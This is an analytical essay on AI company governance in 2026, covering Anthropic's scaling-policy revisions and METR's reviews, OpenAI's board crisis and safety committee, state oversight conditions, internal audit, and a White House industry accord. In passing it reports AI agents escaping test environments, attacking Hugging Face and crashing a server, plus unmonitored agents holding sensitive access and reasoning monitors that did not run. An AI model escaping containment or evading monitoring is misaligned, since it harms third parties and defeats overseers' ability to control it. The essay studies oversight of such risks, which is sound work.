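Even that leverage has limits. From the start, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's securities filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special share of their own, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to take charge only once enough founders have left. Amodei, whose decisions matter most, is one of the founders, so the Trust would have the most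 trouble disciplining him.

### Three years of revisions

The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It is the ninth in less than three years. The table lists the main changes made in earlier versions.

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Introduces safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Extends the interval between tests from three months to six |
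| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrows which insiders ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause and adds Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
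| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Gives the Trust a role in outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

The May 2025 change affected a single footnote. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, such as an employee secretly working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". Any insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights counted as sophisticated. Anthropic could therefore meet its standard without being able to stop the employees best placed to steal a model.

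Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, objected that a safety policy isn't supposed to work by quietly weakening its requirements at the last minute. The exclusion may be defensible, since few organisations can stop a determined engineer who has legitimate access. But Anthropic could have admitted that it would miss the old standard and explained why, which it no longer had to do once it had changed the standard.

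By early 2026 the AI research threshold had also become hard to apply. On February 10 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. It published a report on that risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

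### The end of the pause commitment

The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Version 3.0 has no such requirement. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release when they outpaced its safety measures.

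Some of the more demanding safeguards also became recommendations for the whole industry. One was a security level that RAND defined, at which a company can probably stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic blamed competition and a lack of effective regulation. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead, and the world might be no safer. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

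Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so it could have made the same argument then. It seems to have hoped that rivals or governments would adopt matching rules. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic did warn that it might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Critics reply that if the pause depended on what competitors did, Anthropic should have said so plainly, and that many people, including some who dealt with its staff, understood the promise as unconditional. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

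That last conclusion goes too far, given the burden ASL-3 placed on Anthropic. But the critics are right about the timing. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached.

The old rule also had a less obvious flaw: it gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. The people who judged the test results worked for the company, which might have had to stop training if they found that a model had crossed one. Under version 3.0, such a finding has less serious consequences for the company.

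### What METR found

Anthropic has repeatedly invited METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents, to review its claims about risk. For its March 2026 review, METR examined an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report, and Anthropic revised the report during the review. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic prepared changes to that report too. An internal reviewer might have prompted the same changes, but readers would not have known that they were needed.

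The terms of these reviews vary, and some are restrictive. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to test the model. Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary, though METR approved the final text.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's verdict on part of the August report. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions.

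METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes the agreement less reassuring, because Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

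METR published two further documents on November 5, after a much deeper inquiry. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

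The policy's threshold is a twofold speed-up from AI. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up below two. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report and said that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

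So the number in the public report was defensible, but the report left out Anthropic's own doubt about the most important point, an omission that only someone with both versions could have noticed.

Readers still can't check the number because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's explanation, that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research might help a competitor do the same, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable, though a regulator with a right to the unredacted version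 could check.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline the audit. However, METR's autumn reviews criticised Anthropic on the points it would most want to get right, which is evidence against the idea that these ties make METR timid. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because METR could say that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but could not make the company produce better evidence or hold back a model until it did.

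### A threshold met in a securities filing

In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that does this in the United States must file a document describing the risks to investors, who can sue if it contains a material misstatement or omission.

Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph in that filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past. On November 10, five days after METR's findings, it declared that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on the performance of current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

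A day earlier Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading. It makes sense to count expectations, since the research is already finished by the time test results show faster progress. But outsiders can't easily check a judgement about the future, and forecasts for future models were among the material that Anthropic had kept METR from discussing. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

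Two days after the declaration, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone following the policy through Anthropic's website could have missed the most important decision the company had made under it. Investors with a right to sue learned of the decision before the people the policy is supposed to protect, though the change may have appeared in the filing first only because the lawyers were updating it every week.

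Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Its plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

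### Six weeks, or two to three days

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It had therefore unilaterally delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

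The delay is close to what the original policy would have required, but Anthropic chose it voluntarily. No outsider could have demanded it or can object if the company ends it early. It came only a month after Mowshowitz took the securities filing to mean that Anthropic would not pace itself alone.

In the same essay, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. The wait gives staff some time to notice a problem before the model helps build its successor. Two weeks isn't long, given that Anthropic took about three months to notice an attack by one of its agents earlier in the year. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before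 a much stronger model is used for this research.

Amodei called the training delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei was comparing the delay with the gaps between companies, while the forecasters were estimating its effect on the whole field. Six weeks may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead, but smaller-scale research continues inside the company and competitors carry on as before. The forecasters want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so they were unlikely to be satisfied with six weeks. Still, their estimate supports Anthropic's old complaint that one company can't slow the field down by itself,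 and suggests that Anthropic could make the gesture without doing itself serious harm.

### How the policy compares

Anthropic wanted other companies to copy its policy, and they copied its form. By December 2025 there were twelve published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which appeared that month, scored each one against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

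The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic at the top. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown dangers.

Independent oversight was also weak. Like many companies, Anthropic scored poorly on having a board committee for AI safety. That measure may be a little unfair, because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does some of the same work. But the trustees have many duties besides safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

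The study scored Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite. Dropping the pause would presumably lower the score, while the Risk Reports and outside reviews would raise it. The larger limitation is that the scores cover only written policies. California accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, and a high score for the text would not have prevented such a breach.

### When Anthropic misses its own rules

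Anthropic published its fullest list of shortfalls in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the specified autonomy tests without making the policy update that this arguably required. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they might have underestimated those abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy called for.

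Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems plausible. It then changed the rules to allow six months between tests instead of three, so that staff would not have to rush them. It also concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. If a regulator had set the interval, Anthropic would have needed permission to extend it, which the regulator might have granted.

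The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed more serious problems, judging by the headings in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had repeatedly let its grading process see models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Some of these errors may not have broken the policy. But a company would rather not publish errors like these, and Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing them.

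Anthropic has also met some commitments early. One Roadmap goal was to build an internal system that could get past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic, which set the goal and ran the comparison itself, reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met the goal in October 2026, almost three months ahead of the deadline.

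There is no public record of Anthropic disciplining an executive, withdrawing a model or paying a penalty for failing to follow its own policy. The known consequences are disclosure, bad press and another revision of the policy. California's SB 53 now lets the state penalise a company that breaks its published safety framework, but Anthropic has written a separate "frontier compliance framework" to comply with that law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that this framework is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contains nothing binding on models the company uses only internally. Amodei replied that Anthropic needs the flexibility.

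## OpenAI's board: an internal check and the state conditions placed on it

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees can act only through the directors they elect. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned five days later. OpenAI has since set up a board committee that can halt a model's release, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware made that committee's powers a condition of letting the company restructure.

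### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors owed their duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. By November 2023 the board had six directors, including Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had written a report on Altman's leadership at the request of other directors. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating "an environment not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 9* (2026). On November 17, all four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss Altman. They gave the public little explanation beyond saying that he had not been consistently candid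 with them.

Brockman quit the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and nearly all of the roughly 770 signed a letter threatening to accept. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board then reinstated Altman. Sutskever voted in favour and later testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board.

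Nobody had overruled the directors, and their legal powers did not change during the five days. But employees were free to resign, and Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it on. If the staff had moved there, the board would have controlled OpenAI's name and some contracts, while the same people built much the same models at a company with no nonprofit board above it. The New York Times reported that one director, Helen Toner, told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if the staff had gone to different companies, but they were planning to leave together.

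Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described his company's position at OpenAI to an interviewer by saying "we are below them, above them and around them". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he said he was talking about the technology. Nadella also denied having demanded Altman's return, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Such a demand was largely unnecessary once the job offers were public.

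The directors made things harder for themselves by explaining so little. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers about their reasons. Some of the staff might have sided with the directors if they had published examples to support those reasons, though their lawyers would probably have objected. The directors also went straight to the most severe sanction in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, when a public warning or an outside investigation would have been much easier to survive.

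### The law firm's review

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the new board as part of the deal for Altman's return, formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the events around his dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

OpenAI published a short summary of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. WilmerHale had concluded that the old board acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman, returned him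 to his board seat, and adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter policy on conflicts of interest and an anonymous hotline for staff.

WilmerHale had much broader access than METR would get in 2026, because it worked for the people who controlled the company's records. But a law firm's client decides what to publish, and OpenAI has never released the full findings. Readers of the summary could not tell which of Altman's statements the former directors had considered false, or whether WilmerHale agreed with them.

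Taylor and Summers had taken no part in the dismissal, which counts in their favour. However, the court saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed candidates for the new board. A finding that Altman had to go would also have restarted the crisis that the new directors had joined to end. WilmerHale may well have reached the right conclusion, but outsiders had to take the word of a committee with a strong interest in that conclusion.

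### What came out under oath

Much of the missing evidence emerged because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. He accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. The trial took place in Oakland in the spring of 2026.

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, described "repeated crisis events", resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubs that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing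 to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His explanation is close to WilmerHale's conclusion.

This testimony doesn't flatly contradict the 2024 summary, since the directors complained mainly about honesty, not about a dangerous product. But the summary left out why honesty mattered so much to them. McCauley explained that the nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. Part-time directors learn about safety problems mostly from the executives they are supposed to oversee, so if they can't believe the chief executive, they can't oversee safety either.

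Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Their hired expert, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that if this was true, a board should not tolerate it even if the model turned out to be safe.

The public got sworn evidence about the board crisis two and a half years after it happened, because Elon Musk, a very rich plaintiff with a grudge, sued OpenAI. The court never ruled on what that evidence proved. On May 18, after less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims. His lawyer promised an appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

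### The price of speaking after leaving

Two months after the new board's hotline opened, another dispute showed how little internal channels can achieve if the people running them like things as they are. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign. He estimated that the shares at risk made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

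Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained similar provisions. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI dropped the terms and began releasing former employees from their promises.

Any earlier internal objections from staff had not been enough. The company may never have meant to carry out the threat, but it still worked, because former employees could stay silent without anyone noticing. It also affected the people best placed to tell a regulator or a journalist that the board was missing something. That June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, called for an end to such agreements and for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

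### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced a new safety committee in the same month as the Vox article, shortly after the leaders of its team for controlling very powerful AI resigned. Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team* reports that Altman was a member, along with the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to judge his own decisions.

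That arrangement lasted about four months. In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI turned the Safety and Security Committee into an oversight committee of the board with authority to delay launches. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. Peters lists the other members as D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat after voting to dismiss Altman.

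Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticises the restructuring, found this encouraging but pointed out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers.

Delaying a launch by a few weeks is much easier than dismissing a chief executive, because few engineers will resign over a delay. The committee may therefore be able to use its power in a way the 2023 board could not. The lack of pushback is consistent with this theory, but also with a committee that asks for very little.

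### Where the committee was in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents had been escaping their test environments for about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about any of this.

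Even if someone had, it isn't clear that the committee could have stopped the tests. Its best-known power is to halt a release, and these models were still in development. It also has the right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security", which could easily cover a decision to resume a dangerous test. But OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the phrase.

The committee's role after the attack is better documented. OpenAI put it in charge of overseeing the company's investigation. SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI, the company under review, was regularly briefing the committee on new infrastructure controls and their effects. The committee was also among the recipients of *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter that safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after their dismissal in October.

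Not For Private Gain questions whether part-time directors can do this job without their own staff, and reports no public sign that they have any. Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Lack of money can't be the main obstacle, because the nonprofit held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026), and the company has to lend it staff for free.

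The staff who remain at the company also matter because the committee relies on their tests. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded in July its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The committee gained an expert in September, when Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined it and the nonprofit's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where the OpenAI Foundation said he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants the world to judge developers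 by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can so far verify little of the committee's own work.

### What the two states obtained

In 2024, OpenAI proposed to free its business from its nonprofit's control. Because states supervise charities, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to approve the plan, or at least not object. California's attorney general protects charitable assets held in the state, while Delaware's represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After pressure from both, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

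The restructuring went ahead that October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year, for which the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired her own financial adviser. Her conditions largely match those that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, set in a signed agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The table lists the most important conditions.

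| Condition | How California can check | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change | Still in force |
| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | No specific method | Not For Private Gain calls compliance doubtful after the Hugging Face attack |
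| The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, has a right of approval and can halt releases | A copy of the contract, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | Two formal delays; the contract is not public |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but may attend its meetings | No specific method | Kolter remains chair |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | Public announcement | Christiano joined in September 2026 |
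| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No specific method | No public sign of staff for oversight |
| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | The report itself | Nothing published by September 2026 |
| Senior company staff are available to meet the state quarterly, and a Foundation committee twice a year | The meetings, with an agenda set in advance | Contents private |

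The second condition is the most unusual. Directors of an ordinary company who gave up a profitable launch for safety's sake would have to worry about their duties to shareholders, while OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' profits in such a decision. But nobody can observe what a director was thinking. If the board approves a risky test, the directors can say the mission required it, since OpenAI has always argued that it must stay at the frontier to make AI safe.

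California and Delaware worded the condition about a second director differently. California's text calls for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which on a strict reading means that someone already there in 2025 had to leave the company's board. OpenAI instead recruited a new director, which satisfies Delaware's wording, and even the company's critics have accepted this.

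Disputes between the state and OpenAI over the agreement go to San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement sets no fines and no automatic consequence for a breach, so Bonta would have to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a move of OpenAI's headquarters to Texas. The Foundation would not have to pay for experts to study an escape by OpenAI's AI agents.

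The agreement also does not require OpenAI to report safety incidents or open its records to inspection. Bonta had to subpoena documents about Hugging Face, as any other investigator would, and he eventually brought his lawsuit under other laws.

His strongest threat was to oppose the restructuring, and he gave that up when he signed. His consent depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, so if it withheld any, he could argue that he is no longer bound. But undoing the restructuring of a company that has since been preparing to sell shares to the public would be about as drastic as dismissing its chief executive.

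### The case for reopening the deal

Before the restructuring, more than fifty Californian unions, charities and civic groups had petitioned Bonta to halt it until he had valued the nonprofit's assets and moved that value to independent charities. They had a precedent from the 1990s, when regulators made nonprofit health insurers in California endow new foundations as they became businesses. One of those foundations signed the petition (San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*). In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said that it was complying with its legal obligations and that many of the petition's arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

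The coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, wrote to Bonta again during the Musk trial and asked him to revisit the agreement. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), it sees evidence that OpenAI's leaders considered their own gain when weighing the company's structure, and it believes texts between Altman and Microsoft suggest that Microsoft may have hand-picked the board. Some members suspect that OpenAI withheld important facts from Bonta. The coalition wants an independent valuation and a check on whether the Foundation's governance protects it from conflicts of interest.

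Its later *OpenAI Report Card* adds examples of such conflicts. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. D'Angelo's holding stands out because he has served on the safety committee since it began. However, a supply contract is not a safety decision, and directors can recuse themselves from decisions in which they have a personal interest.

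California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that a robust investigation and long negotiations had secured the proper use of charitable assets and made safety a priority. He does not appear to have agreed to reopen the deal. OpenAI presents the size of the Foundation's stake as evidence that the charity did well. At the Musk trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept it from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more.

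The coalition is right about the conflicts, but its two requests serve different ends. A higher valuation would give the Foundation more to spend on good causes without making the models safer. Moving the money to independent charities, as the first petition proposed, could have left nobody with both a charitable duty and a say over releases. The request about governance is better for safety. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the final deal "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, even though the group considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

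### Auditors who report to the board

McCauley complained that the board depended on the chief executive for its facts. Banks and listed companies deal with this problem partly by having their internal audit team report directly to the board. The team's head, the chief audit executive, proposes an audit plan, and the board approves it. To protect the team's independence, the board, not the managers the team audits, should also make the final decisions on the team's budget and on hiring and firing its head.

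Who an internal auditor reports to can matter a great deal. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, found that the company had disguised billions of dollars in expenses. She reported to the chief financial officer, who was running the fraud and asked her to postpone the audit. Cooper took her findings to the board's audit committee instead, and he lost his job within weeks.

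*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* applies the idea to AI at three levels. Auditors could check the tests of a model's dangerous abilities, the systems around the model (such as monitoring and access controls), or how the company makes decisions, including who can override a safety objection. Checks on the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance changes slowly, so auditors can examine it less often and without holding up a release.

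Outside evaluators mostly test finished models, and the proposal identifies the use of unreleased models inside companies as a gap. The Hugging Face attack and the skipped virus test at Tarn, the invented developer, are both examples of this gap. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests from which the agents escaped. An auditor with access to the logs could have noticed this without special knowledge of AI and told the safety committee before the agents reached Hugging Face.

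According to the proposal, internal auditors would face the same shortage of experts and risk of leaks as an accident board. Major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss most of them, while constant audits would take up the safety teams' time. The proposal tentatively recommends a mixed team, in which an employee leads the work and brings in outside specialists who see only what they need. It also notes that auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company that its founders still run.

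Internal auditors can't halt a release, and they normally don't publish their findings. They can make sure directors know about a problem, but it is still up to the directors to act. At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they would have to act against.

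## Industry pledges: the 2026 White House accord and what earlier promises achieved

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies promised President Trump that each would bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee receive the results. Most of the six had already made joint promises to the Biden administration in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and had kept some of those promises. This time Trump expects the companies to police one another. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear power companies both tried that decades ago, and the nuclear companies did much better.

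### The accord and its four steps

The document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term he told federal agencies that same day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as two pages long, with one page for signatures. Trump signed it, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 promises but not this accord.

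The companies largely wrote the standard themselves. Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drafted a list of principles, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the result, which has four steps:

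1. Each company runs "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether the controls work.
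4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the first three steps and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Banks organise their controls in much the same way, and the steps are sensible. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. OpenAI has had a safety committee with the power to delay launches since 2024. Anthropic regularly invites METR to review its risk reports. It could argue that it has therefore already taken the third step, since the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. The other companies have more to do on the fourth step, since most companies scored poorly in 2025 on having a board committee responsible for AI safety.

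At Tarn, the invented developer that skipped its virus test, the accord would help somewhat. The internal team ought to notice the missing test, the auditor might notice it too, and the board committee would hear about it from people other than the chief executive. But none of the four steps would delay the release while this happens. The reports go to Tarn's own board, and the accord doesn't require Tarn to publish them or show them to the government, so its customers would know no more than before.

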